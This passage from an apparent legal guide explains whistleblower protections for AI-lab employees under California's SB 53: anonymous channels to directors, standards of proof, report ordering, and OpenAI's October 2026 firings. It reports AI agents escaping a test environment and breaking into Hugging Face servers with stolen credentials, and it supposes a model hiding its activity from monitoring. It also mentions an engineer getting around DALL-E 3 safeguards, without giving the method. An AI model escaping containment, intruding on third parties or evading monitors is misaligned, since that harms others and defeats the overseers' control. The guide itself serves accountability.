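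Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the limits, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. He also said developers wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid being dragged into disputes by whistleblowers. LawAI also sees an advantage in the narrower class, because employees who work on these risks are better placed to judge them. The Fifth Circuit had raised a related concern in Atchison's case, that a company could no longer discipline staff over ordinary technical disagreements if every such disagreement involved safety.

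Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable ground for denying legal protection to public disclosures, but a weak one for denying it to most employees. A software engineer who tells a manager about a dangerous model reveals nothing outside the company, and a report to the Attorney General is exempt from public records requests. The argument about expertise is stronger, though the reasonable-cause requirement already screens out employees who do not understand what they have seen. Congress accepted the risk of unfounded complaints when it protected nuclear workers' internal reports in 1992, and it did not limit that protection to inspectors.

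The critics also sometimes overstate the result. Section 1102.5 still protects most employees who report a suspected violation, and SB 53 has created many new duties that a developer could violate. The narrow class matters when the developer has complied with the law but the model is dangerous anyway, a situation in which no other California statute clearly protects an AI employee.

### Which companies the law covers now

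Section 1107.1's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but some of the act's duties apply only to large ones. In January 2026, LawAI listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That list is out of date, and any newer one involves some inference because companies often do not disclose how much computing power they use.

OpenAI remains a large frontier developer. xAI almost certainly is too, because SpaceX now owns it and the $500 million revenue test counts affiliates. Anthropic and Google easily pass the revenue test, and their latest models have very probably passed 10^26 operations, especially since the act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The San Francisco Public Press has described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. Meta and Microsoft also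 pass the revenue test, so their status depends on how much computation went into their own models.

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on its website, so employees can look for one to help judge whether the act covers their company. A company that has published a framework to comply with SB 53 will struggle to deny that the act applies to it. A company without one may fall below the act's thresholds, or it may be violating the act. An employee with reasonable cause to believe there is a violation could report it.

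## Using the anonymous channel to directors that California requires

Under Section 1107.1(e) of SB 53, a large frontier AI developer must run an internal process that lets some employees report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors may be the last to learn of a report, because it goes first to whoever runs the process. Subdivision (e) does not ban retaliation, so an employee who is identified must rely on subdivision (a) for protection, which has stricter conditions.

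### What the company must do with a report

Only large frontier developers have to provide the channel, and only covered employees have a right to use it. Covered employees are those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can open the channel to all employees. LawAI points out that limiting it to covered employees makes it easier to identify who wrote a report, because fewer people could have written it.

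A covered employee can use the channel to report information that they believe "in good faith" indicates a violation of SB 53 or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The section, as FindLaw reproduces it, does not define good faith, which lawyers ordinarily take to mean an honest belief.

The company must then give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. Because it does not know who the employee is, it needs a two-way messaging system, such as a web portal the employee enters with a case number. A telephone line that only records messages would not be enough.

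At least once each quarter, the company must share "the disclosures and responses of the process" with its officers and directors. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to show that person the report, but the exception does not forbid it from doing so. The exception also covers only people whom the employee accuses. If the hypothetical researcher writes that "someone senior" removed the test result from the safety report, the exception may apply to nobody. It also does not prevent the accused officer from running the channel.

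### A report made on January 5

Suppose the researcher uses the channel on Tuesday, January 5, 2027, instead of writing to the chair of the safety committee. The table compares the channel's dates with the deadlines for critical safety incidents, assuming the company discovers the problem the same day. It also includes a federal rule, described in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), that gives public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material to investors.

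| Date in 2027 | What the company must do by then | Does it apply to the researcher's report? |
|---|---|---|
| January 6 | Report a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| January 11 | Disclose a cybersecurity incident that it judged material on January 5, if it is a public company | No |
| January 20 | Report any other critical safety incident to the state | No |
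| About February 5 | Send the researcher a first monthly update | Yes |
| About March 5 | Send a second update | Yes |
| March 31 | Share the report with officers and directors | Yes |

None of the January deadlines applies when a model helps with a biological weapon during a test, because the model has not yet harmed anyone. Merken and Scarcella explain that no broad American law requires developers to tell the public about alarming behavior before it causes concrete harm. The company does not have to show the directors the report for 85 days, and by then the model could have been on sale for most of the quarter.

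On a literal reading, the wait could be even longer, because the law specifies how often the company must share reports but not how soon after receiving them. A company that briefed its directors on January 4 could argue that it had met its duty for the first quarter and had until June 30 to brief them again, almost six months after the researcher's report. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the purpose of quarterly sharing.

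If the report describes a critical safety incident, the company's deadline for reporting it runs from discovery, and the company can hardly deny having discovered an incident once its compliance staff have read a credible account of it. The 24 hours could start before any executive hears about the incident, so the people who monitor the channel have to check it daily and be able to recognize a reportable incident. If the company misses the deadline, employees can report this to the Attorney General. LawAI notes that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed an incident report.

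### What the wording leaves open

SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't describe one. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide for lawyers, recommends channels that are accessible, confidential and monitored by trained staff, but the statute doesn't list these features. LawAI criticizes the act for setting no confidentiality policy and for letting executives control a channel that might receive reports about them. An employee could argue that a channel run by the person being reported is not reasonable, because few people would dare to use it.

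A company could assign the channel to its compliance staff, its lawyers, an outside hotline firm or a director. Lawyers are a risky choice for the employee, partly because the company may later claim that its discussions of the report are covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that such a claim could weaken an employee's case. The employee would struggle to find out who had discussed the report and when.

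It is also unclear whether directors must receive full reports. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) tells employers to share "summaries" each quarter. That word does not appear in the statute, which refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. Managers could soften a warning when they summarize it, and softening of this kind kept bad news from directors in the Enron era. But a full report might reveal its author through details that only a few people know. The reading that best fits the statute's wording and purpose is that directors should get the full text, minus anything that identifies the author.

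The exception for an accused individual suggests that the phrase "officers and directors" covers every other director, since there would otherwise be little need to exclude the accused one. A company might still show reports only to a board committee and claim that this is enough.

Some developers may not have a conventional board. xAI (2026) identifies itself in its June 2026 safety framework as a limited liability company (LLC), and the managers of an LLC often do the work that directors do in a corporation. Google is also an LLC, within the Alphabet group. Under SB 53, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a developer is large, but the developer must share reports with the directors "of the large frontier developer". A company could argue that this phrase means the people who run the subsidiary, and that outside directors at the parent, SpaceX or Alphabet, need not see the reports.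 An employee's report at such a company may therefore not reach the parent's board.

SB 53 does not specify what directors must do with a report. The monthly update must cover the company's "investigation", which implies that the company has to investigate, but the act sets no standard for the investigation and does not require the board to vote, reply or stop a release. A company that neglected the channel would also risk only small fines. LawAI puts the maximum under the Labor Code at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaches of the act's transparency rules.

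### Whether the law protects a report made this way

LawAI reads SB 53 as clearly forbidding retaliation against employees entitled to use the anonymous channel. Subdivision (e) contains no such prohibition, so the protection has to come from subdivision (a), which covers reports to a person with authority over the employee or to another covered employee with authority to investigate.

A compliance officer who runs the channel has authority to investigate and is arguably a covered employee, because handling these reports is part of managing the risk. The argument is weaker for a company lawyer with no safety duties, and it fails for the staff of an outside hotline firm, because they do not work for the developer. The company must also share the report with its officers, including the chief executive, who has authority over every employee. By the end of the quarter, the report should therefore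 have reached someone on the statute's list of recipients. If the company fired the researcher in February, before any officer had seen the report, the researcher's claim would depend on who ran the channel.

The channel is still safer for the researcher than a letter to the committee chair alone, because the report also reaches people who more clearly qualify under the statute as recipients of protected reports. The report should reach the chair too, but the channel is slower and gives the researcher less control over what the chair reads.

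Employees outside the safety team may also have some protection if the company lets them use the channel. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation to someone with authority to discover it, and LawAI argues that a process for reporting violations necessarily leads to such people. This argument applies only to reports of unlawful conduct.

### The gap between good faith and reasonable cause

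An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected against retaliation, as LawAI has pointed out. A covered employee can therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under Section 1107.1 if the company identifies and fires them.

Suppose a covered employee who works on security hears at lunch that a model has been hiding its activity from monitoring software and that managers have ignored it. The employee honestly believes the story and reports it without checking logs that the whole team could access and that would have disproved it. The report meets the good-faith standard, but if the company then dismissed the employee, it would argue that a person with the same training would have checked the logs first.

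A low standard for using the channel brings in early and uncertain warnings, which a company can investigate at little cost, while a right to sue can justify a higher standard. But employees may read a notice inviting good-faith reports and assume that good faith is also enough for legal protection.

The gap is probably narrow for an employee who, like the researcher, has seen evidence firsthand. It is wider for employees who report a danger secondhand, because they need reasonable cause to believe both that the model is dangerous and that the danger meets the act's catastrophic-risk threshold.

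Company policies can make the gap harder to see. OpenAI (2026) defines good faith in its Raising Concerns Policy as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. This is stricter than the ordinary meaning of good faith, but the policy covers far more concerns than SB 53 does, because a concern can need attention without threatening 50 people. An employee who reasonably reports a smaller danger could therefore have OpenAI's promise of protection but no protection under the statute. That promise may be of little use in court. AIWI cautions that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly do so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them, and American technology companies commonly reserve the right to dismiss employees at will.

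### Anonymity and what the employer knew

Employees have good reason to hide their names. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that retaliation after an internal report is not unusual, though not that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones, because most employees who report anything do so internally.

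But anonymity, like the SEC's confidentiality, can make retaliation harder to prove. If the researcher files anonymously in January and is laid off in a reorganization in March, the company will say that nobody involved in the decision knew who wrote the report. Meta has made a similar argument against Attaullah Baig, the former WhatsApp security manager, even though he gave his warnings under his own name.

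A dismissed employee can instead try to prove that the company suspected them of writing the report. For example, they might show that a manager asked each of the only four people who had seen the test result about the report, or that someone searched the company's records for whoever had opened the file. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying. The monthly exchanges increase the risk of being identified, because each answer to an investigator's question may reveal more about the employee's job. The employee also has to prove that they wrote the report, and the case number and the portal's messages are useful evidence of this.

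The company may also suspect the wrong person. Section 1102.5 can protect a colleague who reported nothing, because it also covers retaliation based on an employer's belief that an employee made a report. Section 1107.1 refers only to retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing". If the anonymous report concerned a danger but no violation of law, a colleague mistakenly fired for it might have no claim under either section.

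Exposing a confidential reporter can itself be retaliation. Anthony Menendez worked in accounting at Halliburton, the oilfield services company, and believed the company was recording some revenue too early. He told the SEC and then complained confidentially to the board's audit committee. When the SEC told the company to keep relevant documents, its general counsel inferred that Menendez was the source and named him in an email. An executive then told Menendez's colleagues that the SEC was looking into his allegations. They began to avoid him, and he took leave and eventually resigned.

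The Fifth Circuit upheld Menendez's Section 806 claim in *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014). It asked whether the company's action might dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting, and found that telling Menendez's coworkers he had brought in the SEC easily met that test. He did not have to show that the company meant to punish him. The company needed its staff to keep documents, but it could have told them so without naming anyone. Menendez received $30,000 for emotional distress and damage to his reputation, a modest sum given that he lost his career at the company.

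The decision would help a researcher at a listed developer if the researcher's report also described a fraud on investors. If a compliance officer worked out the researcher's name and sent it to the model team, the researcher could bring a claim without waiting to be fired. The message would also establish what the employer knew and when.

The decision is less certain to help employees under SB 53. California courts don't have to follow the Fifth Circuit, and the state's Supreme Court used a different test in *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), a discrimination case. It asked whether the employer had materially affected the terms and conditions of the job, and rejected a test based only on whether an action would deter complaints. California appeals courts have since applied that approach to Section 1102.5. An employee could still meet this test if colleagues stopped cooperating and the work became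 impossible, but would have a harder case if their name leaked with no visible effect at work.

### What directors must do once they know

Directors' duties come mainly from the law of the state where their company is incorporated, which is Delaware for OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its board.

Delaware's duty of oversight dates from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors and paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the fraud. Chancellor William Allen approved a small settlement but wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court said directors can breach this duty by completely failing to set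 up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its reports.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the first kind of claim. Three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell Creameries. A shareholder obtained the board's records, which showed no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for bringing it to the directors. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and complying with the law in general was not enough. Blue Bell's directors and officers later settled for $60 million.

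By the same reasoning, a company whose main product is frontier AI needs a way for its board to hear about catastrophic risks. The quarterly reports help provide one, which protects directors against the first kind of claim but exposes them to the second. Before March 31, the directors in the researcher's case could truthfully say that nobody had told them about the missing test result. Afterwards, they would need to show what they did about it. They don't have to accept the report as true, but they do have to take it seriously, for instance by questioning the executives, asking someone independent to examine the test and recording their decision.

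A report that alleges a violation of SB 53 probably puts more pressure on directors than one that describes a danger alone. In 2022 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against the directors of SolarWinds over the SUNBURST hack because the shareholders had not shown bad faith or identified any law that the company broke by having poor security. Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk, but SB 53's duties make some AI dangers a matter of legal compliance.

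Shareholders seldom win these cases. Allen called the theory perhaps the hardest in corporate law to win on, and it has become only slightly easier since. Shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were careless. Before they can question any witnesses, they must usually also persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide for itself whether the company should sue. Directors who respond to warnings, even imperfectly, are usually safe. In 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of McDonald's over sexual harassment at the company because they had acted on the warnings they received. In the same litigation, it held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which matters here because under SB 53 the reports go to officers as well.

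The duty gives directors a reason to read reports carefully, but it does not protect the person who wrote them. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, and a dismissed employee gets nothing from it.

### What the AI companies have published

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its reporting policy, so a developer that has published nothing may still have a channel. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detail.

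In April 2024, OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance team runs it, and all staff, including contractors, can use it. OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and gives an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For a safety concern, compliance staff consult experts and may take the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended.

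OpenAI counts a violation of AI safety law as misconduct, so an employee there who reports that a published document violates SB 53 should get the fuller procedure. An employee who describes only a dangerous model may not get it, although SB 53 requires monthly updates on an investigation in both cases. AIWI found in January 2026 that OpenAI's policy also omitted the quarterly reports to directors and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, though OpenAI may provide these in practice. AIWI still judged the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published.

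Anthropic's published channel gives directors a larger role but covers fewer subjects. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, even unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

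However, Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and complies with SB 53 through a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. An employee could discover a breach of SB 53 that does not breach the policy. AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic handled other violations under policies it had not made public. One of those policies may cover the SB 53 channel.

| What SB 53 requires | OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
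|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangers and of SB 53 violations | Both | Breaches of the policy itself |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | One update within 30 days for misconduct, and notice at the end of a safety review | None in its terms on reporting |
| Quarterly sharing with directors | None promised, but staff may take a concern to a board committee | Quarterly updates to the board |
| An exception for accused officers or directors | A check for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases | A board member receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer |

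The other developers have published less. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, surveyed companies for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind pointed to its public code of conduct and xAI answered that its policy was not public. AIWI found that none of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had published a dedicated whistleblowing policy by late January 2026. xAI (2025) says its safety framework complies with SB 53, but an employee would need to see the internal policy to know who reads an anonymous report. Employees of Alphabet and Meta can also use their audit committee's complaint procedures, which reach independent directors but were not designed for warnings about an AI model.

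### How to judge a channel

An employee can check several things before using one:

- **The first reader.** The policy should name the person or team that opens reports and whom they answer to. A channel that leads to the executive responsible for the problem is a poor choice, whatever confidentiality it offers.
- **Who may use it.** An employee outside the safety team can look for a written statement that the channel is open to all staff. OpenAI has one.
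- **Technical traces.** OpenAI states that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. That assurance does not cover records on a company laptop or network.
- **The number of people who know.** If only three people saw a test result, a report that describes it in detail is barely anonymous.
- **Past treatment of reporters.** AIWI suggests looking at court filings, press coverage and colleagues' experiences. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats OpenAI's October 2026 firings as a warning about relying on companies to police themselves.

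The simplest way for a director to test the system is to have someone submit a harmless test report, then check how long it takes to reach the board and how much of its content is left. Directors can also ask for the original reports alongside any summaries, and for the dates on which staff received each report, updated the reporter and closed the case. If a company with thousands of employees has had no reports in a year, the board should find out whether they know about the channel and trust it.

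Directors can also fix some of the statute's weaknesses themselves. They can require staff to send them any report of an imminent danger within a day instead of at the end of the quarter, bar accused executives from seeing reports about themselves, and forbid attempts to identify anonymous reporters. They can also promise to protect every report made in good faith. If the company made that promise binding in its employment contracts, it would cover employees who report in good faith but lack the reasonable cause that the statute requires.

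## Deciding the order, wording and recipients of a report

An employee who wants to report a danger to both the directors and a regulator has to decide whom to tell first. If the company acts against the employee after the first report but before the second, the employee's legal claim will depend on who received the first.

Suppose the researcher works in California, is a covered employee under SB 53, and plans two reports about the test result missing from the safety report. One is the letter to the outside director who chairs the board's safety committee. The other is a written report to the SEC, copied to California's Attorney General, explaining that the company also gave the safety report to investors. The researcher sends one report on January 5, 2027, and plans to send the other on February 5. On January 20, the company fires the researcher because of the first report.

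### Three sequences compared

If the director hears first, the researcher has no Dodd-Frank protection against the firing. Section 806 may cover the letter at a listed developer, and SB 53 and Section 1102.5 may cover it at any developer, but all three claims depend on whether an outside director is a protected recipient, which is unsettled. The researcher could also have a claim under Section 1102.5 if there is evidence that the company expected a report to an agency, such as a line in the letter saying that the researcher would go to the Attorney General next. Sending the letter to a manager as well removes most of the doubt about whether it reached a protected recipient.

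The researcher's legal position is much stronger if they report to the regulators first. One written report to the SEC satisfies the recipient rules of Section 806, Dodd-Frank, SB 53 and Section 1102.5, though each law still has its own conditions on the report's subject. However, the directors, who could stop a release, learn nothing for a month. The SEC's confidentiality would also make it harder to prove that the company knew about the report.

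Reporting to everyone on the same day avoids the delay. The main remaining risk is that the company learns only of the letter to the director and fires the researcher for that. Copying a manager helps here too. The letter could also mention that the SEC has the same information, which would make it easy to prove that the company knew of the SEC report but would give up the confidentiality the SEC offers. The order within the day matters little because Dodd-Frank can protect an internal report made before the one to the SEC, as National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post-Digital Realty* explains.

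The table shows which laws would protect the researcher against the firing on January 20.

| Who hears on January 5 | Listed developer | Private developer | What the researcher has lost by January 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside director | Unsettled under Section 806 and California law | Unsettled under California law | Any Dodd-Frank claim over the firing |
| An outside director and a manager | Section 806 and California law | California law | Any Dodd-Frank claim over the firing |
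| The SEC and the Attorney General | Section 806, Dodd-Frank and California law | Dodd-Frank and California law | Two weeks in which the directors could have acted, and perhaps proof that the company knew |
| All of them | Section 806, Dodd-Frank and California law | Dodd-Frank and California law | No claim, but confidentiality if the letter mentions the SEC |

Telling directors first is riskier at a private developer, where Dodd-Frank is usually the only federal claim. But an employee whose report has nothing to do with investors loses no Dodd-Frank protection by telling directors first, because the law would never have applied. That employee can start with a manager or the Attorney General and have California's protection from the first day, if the subject of the report qualifies.

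### New York's duty to try the employer first

A same-day report can cause a problem under New York's Labor Law 740, which generally makes employees try a supervisor before a public body. They must also allow "a reasonable opportunity to correct" the problem, according to New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. An employee can skip this step in five situations:

- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
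- The employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence.
- The problem could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
- The employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone.
- The employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

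An engineer in New York who learns on Friday that a dangerous model will go on sale on Monday could rely on the first exception. An engineer whose manager has read the test results and approved the release anyway could rely on the last. The duty applies only to employees who approach a public body themselves, not to those who answer questions in an investigation it is already conducting.

An employee who skips the step without an excuse loses New York's protection for the external report, but not for a report to the supervisor. Federal protection doesn't depend on the state rule, so an engineer with a securities claim can still tell the supervisor and the SEC on the same day.

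### The 120-day rule

Employees who report internally first can keep their place in the SEC's reward program. When the SEC (2010) proposed the program's rules, it was concerned that cash rewards could weaken companies' compliance systems, and it wanted employees to be able to use those systems without losing their status as the original source. The final rules gave employees more time to go to the SEC after reporting internally than the proposal had. They also let an employee take credit for whatever the company's investigation finds and passes to the agency, which the SEC noted could lead to a larger award.

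Under the current text of eCFR's *Other definitions*, an employee who reports through a company's internal procedures and gives the SEC the same information within 120 days can have the SEC treat the date of the internal report as the date of the SEC report. The same applies to an employee who went first to Congress, another federal authority or a state attorney general. For an internal report made on January 5, 2027, the 120 days end on May 5.

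The earlier date counts only "for purposes of evaluating your claim to an award" and does not satisfy the separate requirement to write to the SEC before the retaliation. If the company fires the researcher on January 20 and the researcher writes to the SEC on February 1, the report can keep its January 5 date for an award but cannot support a Dodd-Frank claim over the firing. An employee who believes they are protected during the 120 days could wait until April and have no protection under that law until then.

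A private letter to one director may not preserve the date of the report. The rule covers reports made through a company's "internal whistleblower, legal, or compliance procedures", and the anonymous channel under SB 53 or an audit committee's complaint system fits that description better than an unofficial letter does.

For some people, the 120 days are a waiting period rather than a deadline. Directors, officers, compliance staff and internal auditors who learn of a violation through their work usually cannot earn an award until 120 days after they tell the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. They can qualify sooner if they reasonably believe that investors face substantial financial injury or that the company is obstructing an investigation. A compliance officer who runs an SB 53 channel might therefore wait four months before writing to the SEC,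 to qualify for an award. Protection from retaliation does not depend on award eligibility, so the officer could get it by writing to the SEC at once, though that report might not earn an award.

### The Jones letters and the wording of a report

On March 6, 2024, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, raised concerns about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model to make images. He sent one letter to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and another to the Microsoft board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) asked the directors for independent investigations of how management marketed the product and of the conduct of Microsoft's legal department.

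The Microsoft engineer had already spent three months raising the problem elsewhere. In December 2023 he found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards and told Microsoft, which sent him to OpenAI. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3*, he submitted the details on December 9, got no response, and posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn five days later. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he remove the letter, and he did. On January 30 he wrote to two senators, a representative and Washington State's attorney general.

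*Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the FTC confirmed receiving the whistleblower's letter. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended its internal reporting channels to him.

Section 806, which covers Microsoft as a listed company, includes the FTC and members of Congress as protected recipients, but not Washington's attorney general, OpenAI's board or LinkedIn readers. Jones attached copies of his letters to the FTC and the politicians when he wrote to Microsoft's directors. If the company had later fired him, it could hardly have denied that its board knew about those reports.

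The subject would have been a bigger obstacle. Jones contrasted the danger with Microsoft's public statements, such as an advertisement with the tagline "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." and an app-store rating that listed the product as suitable for everyone. He wrote that managers knew about the harmful images, and he gave the directors more than 200 examples. His account was well suited to the FTC, which acts against companies that deceive consumers. But he mentioned shareholders only in passing and did not claim that Microsoft had misled them or obtained money by deception. A lawyer bringing a claim under Section 806 would have had to explain which of the listed violations Jones had in mind. The same difficulty led a judge to dismiss Attaullah Baig's claim against Meta.

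Jones also quoted Microsoft's public statement that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and told the directors that he had found the channels confusing and immature. That passage could have supported a securities claim if Microsoft had made the same statement to investors and Jones had said so.

The researcher can avoid this difficulty with a few sentences, each of which supports a different claim:

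- "In a test on December 10, the model gave expert-level help with making a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people." This describes a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and a danger under New York law.
- "The safety report that we published on December 18 leaves out this result and says that we found no such ability." This identifies a false statement, which may violate SB 53, so that Section 1102.5 can apply too.
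- "The company gave the same report to investors, and I believe that it misled them." This provides the link that Section 806 and Dodd-Frank require.

The last sentence helps only if the researcher believes it. An employee who adds an accusation to improve a future lawsuit may have to defend it under oath, and a careless accusation can make the rest of the letter less credible. It is better to separate what the employee saw from what the employee inferred. The letter should also leave out the model's instructions for making the weapon, because directors can understand the problem without them.

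### Records and company documents

Employees may later have to prove when they made a report, what it contained and who received it. The SEC requires this proof from anyone who wants it to use the date of an earlier report when deciding an award. Company reporting systems do not always provide such proof. Jones complained that Microsoft's email address for AI concerns led to five employees' inboxes and issued no tracking number.

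An employee may also lose access to records on a work laptop without warning. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, said that the company dismissed him in a meeting and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. An employee dismissed this way can still consult a private note of the report's date, recipients and general subject, which need not contain anything confidential.

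Copying the company's documents is much riskier than describing them. Section 806 and the SEC's retaliation rule both protect "lawful" acts, so an employee who breaks into a colleague's files may lose protection for what follows. The SEC will not base an award on information an employee obtained by means a court finds criminal, and it generally excludes privileged attorney-client communications.

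California's general law, Section 1102.5, has a broader exclusion. As printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), it does not protect employees from action their employer takes against them for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets or of privileged communications with lawyers. An AI developer could call almost any unpublished test result a trade secret. SB 53's section has no such exclusion, so a covered employee who reports a result to the Attorney General is in a better position than a colleague who has to rely on Section 1102.5.

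The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That wording does not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law.

How much an employee takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee had copied almost 11 gigabytes of company data before suing over an alleged fraud on the government. The Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether to make an exception for whistleblowers, but said they would at least have to show why they reasonably needed the particular documents. The researcher can often avoid the issue by giving the title, date and location of the test record. The SEC or the Attorney General can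 then demand it, and the committee chair can ask the executives for it.

### Agreements that block reports

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using a confidentiality agreement to keep an employee from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, even if the agreement appears to forbid any report outside the company. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, makes an exception for agreements that protect information about a lawyer's representation of a client. It also allows SEC staff to speak directly with an employee who has contacted them, without the consent of the company's lawyers.

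The rule is not limited to employers. Bishop observes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that its wording could apply to anyone. He was writing about a settlement in which the SEC accused a broker-dealer and two investment advisers of impeding their clients.

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against KBR, an engineering contractor. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening them with discipline if they discussed the matter without its legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced, but KBR still paid a penalty of $130,000 (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Rule 21F-17 Violations*). The settlements reviewed in *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* mostly concern separation agreements and similar documents, so departing employees have particular reason to check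 what they sign.

Rule 21F-17 does not protect an employee who wants to warn a state agency about a danger unrelated to securities, though California's limits on confidentiality agreements may help. Neither gives an employee a general right to discuss confidential work with people outside the company.

### OpenAI's October 2026 firings

OpenAI's dispute with three former employees concerns that kind of outside contact. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

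On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed both men and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later cited a "thorough investigation" and violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published the details, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

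The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. According to Koch, Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT staff to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

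On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press or dealing with outside parties beyond their job mandates. They write that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with them.

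The public evidence does not settle which account is right. The three wrote the letter after they were fired, so the protected activity in a retaliation claim would have to be something they had reported earlier. The letter describes Balesni's discussions with directors and senior executives, but does not mention a specific report that OpenAI was breaking the law or creating a catastrophic risk.

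### Whether an outside evaluator is a protected recipient

If a developer instead admitted to firing the hypothetical researcher for telling only an outside evaluator about the missing test result, the researcher would have little protection under any of the laws covered here.

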